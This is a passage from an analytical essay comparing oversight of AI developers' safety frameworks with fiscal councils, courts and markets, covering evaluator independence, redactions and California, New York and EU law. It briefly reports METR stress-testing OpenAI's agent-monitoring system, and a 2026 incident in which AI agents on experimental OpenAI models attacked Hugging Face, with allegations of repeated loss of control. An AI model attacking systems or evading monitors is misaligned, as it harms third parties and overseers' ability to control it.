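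Developers also choose their own reviewers, which experts quoted in Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026) see as a threat to independence. Governments often choose the members of fiscal councils too, but a minister usually can't pick a different council each year. Anthropic says evaluators should hold no shares in the company they evaluate. That rules out one conflict of interest, but a developer could still pick the evaluator it expects to be most lenient. Conflicts can also arise when a developer invests in an evaluator, as Anthropic did in 2025 with Goodfire, which now assesses OpenAI. OpenAI's protocols cover cooling-off periods and the disclosure of conflicts.

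Government testing institutes avoid some of these difficulties. Taxpayers fund Britain's AI Security Institute, so it doesn't need a contract from Anthropic or OpenAI, and it can hire specialists. But it can test unreleased models mainly because developers let it. The EU's AI Office can legally demand access for its own evaluations, though it also uses outside expertise, including technical help from METR. Governments also have their own interests. A minister who wants a data centre in the country, or a security agency that wants to keep a capability secret, may not welcome a damaging public report.

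### What evaluators may publish

Amodei said in September that evaluators should be able to publish their main findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI said days later that they should have "editorial independence". But two people told Reuters that Anthropic and OpenAI privately sought significant control over publication because they feared losing trade secrets. The companies discussed having employees watch the evaluators work and preventing anyone embedded at one company from working at another at the same time.

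The fear is reasonable, since a description of how Anthropic doubled its rate of progress would interest every rival. But outsiders often need the same information to judge the risk. A finance ministry rarely has this problem, because other countries gain little from learning how it collects tax.

As Boero explains in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026), Anthropic can't veto METR's reports, but it can require redactions. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (5 November 2026) shows how much redactions can matter. METR was free to give its overall conclusions, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could help other developers move faster.

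Readers therefore saw METR's conclusion but only part of the analysis behind it. METR thought Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at around twice the earlier rate, but would not have been surprised by 1.3 times or 3 times. One estimate, based on benchmark scores, was 1.9 times, with a likely range of 1.5 to 2.8. It fell to 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration.

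These differences matter because Anthropic's threshold is set at a doubling, and other researchers can't check the hidden evidence to settle them. By contrast, when a fiscal council and a finance ministry disagree about next year's deficit, economists elsewhere can make their own forecast from published accounts.

METR could, however, disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its findings depended on them, so readers would know if a report was incomplete. Apollo Research has a similar right at OpenAI to explain publicly what limits it worked under. Apollo calls this "meta-transparency" and considers it essential. OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for a delay before publication.

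Heavy redaction isn't inevitable. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* covered AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR found that, apart from the redactions noted in the report, the companies had removed nothing important to its conclusions. But the report dealt with a different subject, and companies may guard the secrets of faster research more closely.

The clearest benefit of access came from comparing the public and private versions of one document. In the public August report, Anthropic said AI had made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic was less certain in the private version. Its central estimate there was just below two. Anthropic thought this was more likely to be too high than too low, but also said that an overall factor above two "seems plausible".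 METR suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more.

A fiscal council does much the same when it points out that a minister's forecast is at the favourable end of the ministry's own range. Anthropic disclosed that it had met the research threshold five days after METR's findings. The findings may have influenced the disclosure, but the company had already warned that it might soon meet the threshold, so the timing is weak evidence of influence.

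### How the arrangements compare

Anthropic's policy also provides for outside reviews of some Risk Reports and requires the Long-Term Benefit Trust to approve some reports. This approval power gives the Trust more formal influence than any evaluator, but outsiders can't check its reasoning if it keeps that reasoning private.

| Monitor | Access | Funding | Who chooses it | Publication and redaction |
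|---|---|---|---|---|
| A well-protected fiscal council | Legal right to government data | Public money, ideally fixed for several years | Government or parliament, for fixed terms | Publishes when it wants |
| METR at Anthropic | Similar to an employee's | No payment from Anthropic; free use of its models | Anthropic | No veto; Anthropic can require redactions, which METR can disclose |
| Accenture at Anthropic | Meant to be comparable to an employee's, with details still to settle | Anthropic pays directly | Anthropic | No agreed standard for reporting |
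| OpenAI's four assessors | On site, for agreed tasks and in some cases for a fixed period | A mix of non-profits and firms with other products to sell | OpenAI | They publish; OpenAI can redact and ask for delays |
| Government institutes | Mostly voluntary; a legal right for the EU's AI Office | Public money | Government | The institute or its government decides, within limits on confidential material |
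| Outside review under Anthropic's policy | A fuller version of the Risk Report than the public gets | Depends on the reviewer | Anthropic, sometimes at the Trust's request | METR has published its reviews, with redactions |
| Long-Term Benefit Trust | Through its role in the company's governance | Part of Anthropic's own structure | Existing trustees | Works mainly in private |

METR's position at Anthropic is most like a fiscal council's in its access, which in some ways is greater, because few councils have staff inside the finance ministry. But its position is much less secure, because it has no fixed term and no equivalent of the OBR's right to produce an assessment whether or not the Treasury wants one.

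Developers also have no general duty to respond to outside evaluators, though Anthropic has sometimes done so. METR (2026) found that the section on automated research in the company's February Risk Report did not adequately support its conclusion. METR then expected Anthropic to change the public version and published an updated review to reflect the planned changes. A written rule could make such responses routine, for example by giving a developer 30 days to accept each of an evaluator's recommendations or explain publicly why it would not.

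### When a finding changes what a company does

In October METR published results from a pilot stress test of the system OpenAI uses to monitor its own AI agents. OpenAI has since said that it fixed all the problems affecting the safeguards it relies on in practice, according to Reuters' *AI safety group METR finds flaws in OpenAI's internal monitoring system* (2026). METR has not evaluated the fixes. A week later, OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) described in general terms the current system and how the company tests it, including through audits of internal activity and deliberate attempts to defeat the system.

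This did not require pressure from voters or investors. OpenAI wanted its monitoring to work, so it had reason to act on what METR told it. The repairs were also presumably much easier than postponing a major model. Monitors can improve compliance when a developer breaks its commitments through ignorance or carelessness, which may be common in a field where companies often misjudge their own models.

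When a company already knows about a problem and would lose money by fixing it, an evaluator can expose the breach, but someone else has to penalize it. The fiscal evidence is consistent with this, since strong fiscal councils are associated with better forecasts but only slightly smaller deviations from debt limits.

A breach that becomes public may still cost a developer very little. In the earlier example, a developer would gain $220 million by releasing a model early and had a 40% chance of being found in breach. Suppose an evaluator raises that chance to 90%. If exposure would cost $400 million, the expected loss is $360 million and the developer keeps its promise. If exposure would cost only $100 million, the expected loss is $90 million and the developer still releases the model early.

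British bondholders reacted within days in 2022 because they were losing money. Hungarian voters could see what had happened to their council and re-elected the government. An AI developer's position may be closer to Hungary's, since the people who would suffer from a catastrophic misuse of its model mostly aren't its customers or shareholders. Exposure would still have some value, because employees could object with better evidence, the Trust could question the chief executive, and legislators would have a record to use in writing a law. But these effects are slow, and a dangerous release may not leave much time for them.

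Developers could commit in advance to specific consequences for an evaluator's findings. Some of Anthropic's promises and OpenAI's escape clause already depend on how safe their rivals' models are, but each company now judges that for itself. METR has worked inside both companies, so it could in principle tell each whether the other's safeguards were adequate without revealing how those safeguards work. Both companies would have to accept METR's verdict and let it publish the same verdict. A ban on evaluators working at two developers at once would make this harder, although METR could use separate teams.

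## Courts, fines and markets as enforcers

A developer that breaks a promise will probably do so again if the consequences are minor, even if an evaluator can show the breach. Governments that break fiscal rules may face fines from other governments, lose in court, or have to pay their lenders more interest.

### The fines Spain and Portugal never paid

By 2016 EU ministers had three times extended Spain's deadline for getting its deficit under 3% of GDP, and had twice extended Portugal's. PubAffairs Bruxelles' *Excessive deficit procedure* (2016) puts Spain's 2015 deficit at 5.1% of GDP and Portugal's at 4.4%. On 12 July 2016 the ministers found that neither country had taken effective action. According to Transparency International EU's *Fudging the Eurozone budget rules*, this was the first time sanctions could have applied since the EU strengthened its rules after the euro crisis.

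That reform was meant to stop governments from protecting one another, as they had in 2003 when Germany and France escaped sanctions. A fine recommended by the European Commission would take effect unless governments representing roughly two-thirds of the population voted against it. The standard fine was 0.2% of GDP, which meant about €2 billion for Spain, according to Agence Europe's *European Commission proposes cancelling sanctions against Spain and Portugal* (2016), and €358.7 million for Portugal.

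The Commission recommended fines of zero. The ministers could have raised them to the full 0.2%, as the European Commission's *Stability and Growth Pact* pointed out, but they accepted the recommendation and gave both countries more time. Although the reform had made it harder for ministers to block a fine, it could not make the Commission propose one.

*Council Implementing Decision (EU) 2017/2350* (Council of the EU, 2017) explains why ministers cancelled Portugal's fine for breaking a fiscal commitment. They found no exceptional circumstances, because the economy had been recovering since 2013, and they rejected Portugal's argument that a fine would make the deficit harder to correct. They instead cited Portugal's earlier budget cuts and its new commitments, which included extra savings of 0.25% of GDP.

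Politics also mattered, since Spain had a caretaker government and Portugal's depended on a fragile left-wing alliance. The Local quotes the economic affairs commissioner, Pierre Moscovici, as saying that sanctions, "even symbolic ones, would not have been understood by the public". He may have been right about these two cases. Portugal's deficit fell to about 2% of GDP in 2016 and Spain's was below 3% in 2018, so both countries met their new deadlines, though growing economies helped. But the decision not to fine them gave other governments less reason to fear a fine.

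The Local also mentions opposition to sanctions from frequent overspenders such as France and Italy, whose ministers might one day need the same leniency. Suppose a minister thinks fining Spain €2 billion would improve discipline across the euro area, a benefit worth €100 million to her country. If there is a 10% chance her country will later face a similar fine, and Spain would return the favour, leniency is worth €200 million to her country, so she votes against the fine even though she believes in the rule. An industry body in which AI developers judged one another's breaches would have the same problem.

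The EU has been more willing to punish false reporting than large deficits. It fined Spain about €19 million in 2015 because the Valencia region had misreported its health spending, and Austria about €27 million in 2018 because Salzburg's debt had been misreported. Ministers can defend a large deficit as good policy, but few want to defend a false figure. Penalties for lying about AI safeguards may likewise be easier to impose than penalties for having weak ones.

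Since 2024 the EU's fines have been smaller but recurring, at up to 0.05% of GDP every six months until the government acts. For Portugal in 2016 that would have been about €90 million each time. A smaller fine may be easier to impose, but it still requires a vote.

### Germany's court cancels €60 billion

Germany's Constitutional Court could act without other governments' permission. In April 2021 parliament declared a pandemic emergency, which let the government borrow €60 billion more than the debt brake allowed. The government did not need the money. In February 2022 a new coalition transferred the unused borrowing authority to a climate fund and backdated the change to 2021. The government could then borrow the money in later years without counting it towards those years' limits.

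A group of 197 opposition members of parliament challenged the move. On 15 November 2023 the court declared it void, for reasons set out in Federal Constitutional Court's *Second Supplementary Budget Act 2021 is void* (2023). Any one of three grounds would have been enough:

- The government had not adequately explained how the climate spending would deal with the effects of the pandemic.
- Emergency borrowing counts only for the year of the declared emergency, so a government can't store it in a fund for later.
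- Parliament passed the change to the 2021 budget after 2021 had ended.

The court's first ground added a requirement that few escape clauses contain. The court left politicians a wide choice of how to respond to an emergency, but required them to justify their borrowing in more detail as the crisis receded and with each repeated use of the clause. A similar test for OpenAI's competitor clause would require the company to give more evidence each time it extended an exemption.

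The ruling removed €60 billion from the fund at once. According to Clean Energy Wire, the government had to cut its plans by that amount or find the money elsewhere. It froze new spending commitments and asked parliament to declare another emergency, for 2023. Arguments over later budgets helped break up the coalition in November 2024.

Before the ruling, Germany's government could store borrowing in a fund and so spend more than the debt brake allowed without changing the rule. Once the court banned this, the government had to cut spending, raise taxes or change the constitution. In 2025 the Christian Democrats, whose members had brought the case, helped pass the amendment that exempted most defence spending. Strict enforcement stopped one form of evasion but gave the government more reason to change the rule, though it had to do so openly and with a two-thirds majority.

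This kind of enforcement would be harder to copy for AI than it looks. The judgment came 21 months after the law took effect. Anthropic published eight versions of its policy in the 21 months to July 2026, so a court that took as long might rule on a version the company had long since replaced. A court also can't undo the release of a model that thousands of people have copied, whereas it can cancel permission to borrow money that nobody has spent. Courts would be more useful if they acted before a release, which they can do by granting an injunction.

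### Why lenders react late

Bond investors can discipline a government without a vote or a lawsuit. If they think a government has a 2% chance each year of a default that would cost them half their money, they need about one percentage point of extra interest to compensate. A government that borrows more should therefore pay slightly higher interest long before it is in serious trouble.

The warning from bond markets often comes late. In 2007 Greece's government debt was about equal to its annual GDP, but it paid less than half a percentage point more than Germany on ten-year bonds. By early May 2010 the gap was more than nine points. Before the crisis, investors relied on false Greek statistics, and many assumed that other euro members would rescue Greece if necessary.

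Lenders can also react abruptly because their fears can be self-fulfilling. In the earlier debt-limit example, a rise in the interest rate from 5% to 6% cut the highest sustainable debt from 102% of GDP to 76.5%. If that country owed 90%, its debt would be sustainable at 5%, but nervous lenders could make it insolvent within weeks by demanding 6%.

Lenders had far more influence on Portugal than the EU's fines did. After several months of pressure on its bonds, the government asked for help in April 2011 and got a €78 billion package of loans. The package was more than 200 times the fine that ministers cancelled five years later, and it came with a demanding programme of reforms. But the pressure arrived when the economy was weak and cuts did the most damage. Acalin and colleagues found lower interest rates after countries adopted debt rules, which suggests that lenders do pay attention in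 calmer times, but they did not react strongly enough to prevent the euro crisis. Pressure that came as late as it did in Portugal would be no use against an AI catastrophe.

### Laws that turn frameworks into duties

Developers' frameworks now have some legal force. California's law on frontier models, SB 53, took effect in January 2026. Under the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), large developers must "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework, so a developer that violates its own framework also violates the law. The framework must explain how the developer sets capability thresholds, applies safeguards, uses outside evaluators and manages the risks of models used internally.

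New York's RAISE Act, as amended in 2026, closely follows California's SB 53. Illinois has also passed a law, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes an emerging consensus among such laws on implementing and publishing frameworks. But the federal government has opposed state regulation of frontier AI, and a federal law could override SB 53.

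The EU's AI Act requires developers of models with systemic risk to test them, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. A voluntary code of practice describes one way to comply, which includes keeping a safety framework and following it. Developers that don't sign the code, such as Meta, which declined in 2025, have to show that they comply by other means.

| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | EU, AI Act and code of practice |
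|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations; the framework duties apply to those with revenue above $500 million | Much the same developers as in California | Developers that offer models with systemic risk in the EU, presumed above 10²⁵ operations |
| Must it follow its own framework? | Yes, as well as publish it | Yes, as well as publish it | Yes, if it signed the code; others must still meet the Act's duties |
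| When it changes the text | Publish the new version and a justification within 30 days of a material change | Publish the new version and a justification within 30 days of a material change | Signatories give the AI Office the new version, with a log of how and why it changed |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
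| Position in December 2026 | In force; the state has sued OpenAI, but the title page of its complaint cites older laws | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | Duties began in August 2025, but the Commission could not fine model developers until August 2026 |

None of these laws would have exposed the unannounced changes that Zhu found. California and the EU require a developer to explain a revision, but neither requires the explanation to identify every commitment that changed. Zhu proposes adding that requirement.

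For a company with revenue of $50 billion, the maximum penalty is $1 million under California's law, or 0.002% of revenue, and $1.5 billion under the EU's. For the smallest company that has to publish a framework under California's law, $1 million is 0.2% of revenue, the same share that the EU's fines would have taken of Spain's and Portugal's GDP.

In the earlier example, a developer stood to gain $220 million from releasing a model too soon, against an expected loss of $160 million. With a 40% chance of being found in breach, a $1 million fine raises the expected loss only to $160.4 million, so the developer still releases the model. The fine would have to exceed $150 million for the expected loss to outweigh the gain. A fine near the EU's maximum would be large enough, but officials can impose far less than the maximum, as the Spanish and Portuguese cases show.

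### The first big case uses older laws

In July 2026, AI agents running on experimental OpenAI models attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The attack lasted about two and a half days and involved hundreds of agents, according to the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*. OpenAI says it learned of the attack only days later, when Hugging Face told it.

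Pho (2026) reports in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* that SB 53 did not cover the attack. The law's definitions suggest why. Losing control of a model counts as a "critical safety incident" only if someone dies or is injured. Other kinds of incident must involve either harm from a catastrophic risk (more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage) or a model that deceives its developer in a way that makes such a catastrophe more likely. California's governor had vetoed a broader bill in 2024.

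California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, had other powers. His office opened a formal investigation and in September announced a demand for information (California Attorney General, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). He sued OpenAI in San Francisco on 16 November (Barmann, *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight*, 2026). The complaint's title page cites the state's unfair competition law and a public nuisance statute. Bonta alleges that OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards, failed to follow its internal policies and withheld information from investigators. He also says that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. No court has yet ruled on these allegations.

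The older laws may be stronger than the new one. Under the unfair competition law, a court can order a company to stop what it is doing and fine it up to $2,500 per violation. If each misled customer counts as one violation, a company that misled 60,000 customers could be fined up to $150 million. In 2020 a California judge ordered Johnson & Johnson to pay $344 million over misleading marketing of pelvic implants, and an appeal court later reduced this to $302 million.

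It also matters who can sue. Germany's opposition could take the government to court because a quarter of the members of parliament can start such a case. Only the attorney general can sue under SB 53's penalty clause, so nobody else can step in if he is busy or worried about driving away a large employer.

Private groups can sue under the unfair competition law, but they must show that they lost money or property. Four non-profits are trying to do this in Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), which names Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI companies and seeks an injunction rather than a fine.

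### Do binding promises reward vagueness?

California's law mostly enforces whatever a developer has promised. A law could instead specify which capabilities require which safeguards, or how long a developer must wait before a release. Since 2011, British law has similarly required the Treasury to publish fiscal targets but has let it choose them, and governments have repeatedly rewritten them. The EU treaty, by contrast, sets the 3% deficit limit itself.

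If the law enforces only what a developer promised, a careful company can end up worse off than a vague one. Suppose one developer makes 20 precise promises and keeps 19, while another says 20 times that it will take "appropriate measures". The first could face a $1 million penalty, while a court would struggle to find a breach by the second, even though it has done less for safety. The first company's lawyers will probably advise it to make some of its promises less precise.

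A company can also separate its legal promises from its voluntary ones. GovAI notes that Anthropic has written a Frontier Compliance Framework to meet its statutory obligations, alongside its better-known Responsible Scaling Policy. Zhu found that the compliance framework's change log described four versions between December 2025 and July 2026, but that Anthropic had withdrawn the first three from the site where it publishes the framework. Readers therefore could not check the changes Anthropic described against the old texts.

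A company may have an innocent reason to keep its voluntary policy separate from its SB 53 framework, since a policy that also recommends what the whole industry should do makes a poor legal standard. But the separation could let the company keep its boldest promises in the voluntary policy, which is harder to enforce. A court might decide that the voluntary policy also counts as a framework under SB 53, because the law defines the term broadly.

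There is no clear evidence yet that legal force has made frameworks weaker. In Zhu's figures, weakenings made up a slightly smaller share of changes to existing commitments in 2026 than before. But some developers may have loosened their frameworks before the law took effect, and Anthropic had other reasons for its February rewrite. GovAI reports that one reason was the company's incentive not to declare that it had reached a threshold, because doing so had onerous consequences. Legal penalties create the same incentive.

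Supporters of SB 53 reply that disclosure has to come first. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report by 13 writers, argues that AI changes so quickly that legislators could lock ineffective rules into law by acting too soon, but would leave the public exposed by waiting. Developers have much of the expertise, so the law lets them design their own safeguards and requires them to disclose evidence that legislators can use later. One of the writers has since joined Anthropic, and a member of the report's advisory group has joined OpenAI.

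The reply is reasonable, because if California had written detailed requirements for elicitation or classifiers in 2023, many would already be out of date. Legislators can also compare even a vague framework with other companies' frameworks and with what went wrong.

But it depends on someone checking the evidence and on legislators using it. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) objects that SB 53 has no systematic way to verify compliance and relies on journalists, whistleblowers and a suspicious attorney general. Winshell (2025), in *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line*, reports that legislators weakened the bill after the industry lobbied against it. The first official summary of incidents, due in January 2027, won't identify the companies involved. The law's required yearly review covers the definitions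 of who must comply, but not what a framework must contain.

California may legislate without waiting for much more evidence. At the start of December 2026, Bonta and a state senator introduced a bill to set "speed limits" on AI development, according to CBS News' *California AG, state senator, introduce bill to strengthen AI guardrails* (2026). Such a law would set at least some of the content of safety commitments itself, rather than leaving it all to developers. Legislators could also combine the two approaches by requiring a few minimum safeguards with heavy penalties, and punishing breaches of any extra promises more lightly, or only when the company hides them. A developer would then have less to lose by promising more than the minimum.

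### Investors, insurers and customers

Securities law gives a developer that sells shares to the public a strong reason to be honest. Investors who lose money can sue if its prospectus contains a materially false statement or omits something important. That may be why Anthropic stated in its prospectus, and not on its safety pages, that it had met its AI research threshold.

Securities law protects investors rather than the people a model might harm. A company can comply with it by warning investors that it may release a dangerous model. The rise in Anthropic's shares after it announced its delays is weak evidence of whether investors would punish recklessness.

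Insurers have more in common with bondholders, because they lose money when things go wrong and can charge a careless company more in advance. A cyber insurer could, for example, charge a developer less if it lets outsiders test its monitoring. But the non-profits' complaint cites a warning in Anthropic's amended prospectus that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident. If insurers pay only the first $10 billion of a $1 trillion loss, their premiums will reflect only that 1% and give the developer little reason to prevent the rest.

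Customers can act faster than courts. A large customer could write a developer's safety commitments into its contract, then leave or claim damages if the developer broke them. There is little evidence that customers have done this on a scale that would change a developer's decisions. They notice leaked data and unreliable models, which affect them directly. The risk that a model could help a stranger make a weapon gives a bank that uses it to write software much less reason to switch, particularly if the safest alternative is slower or costs more.
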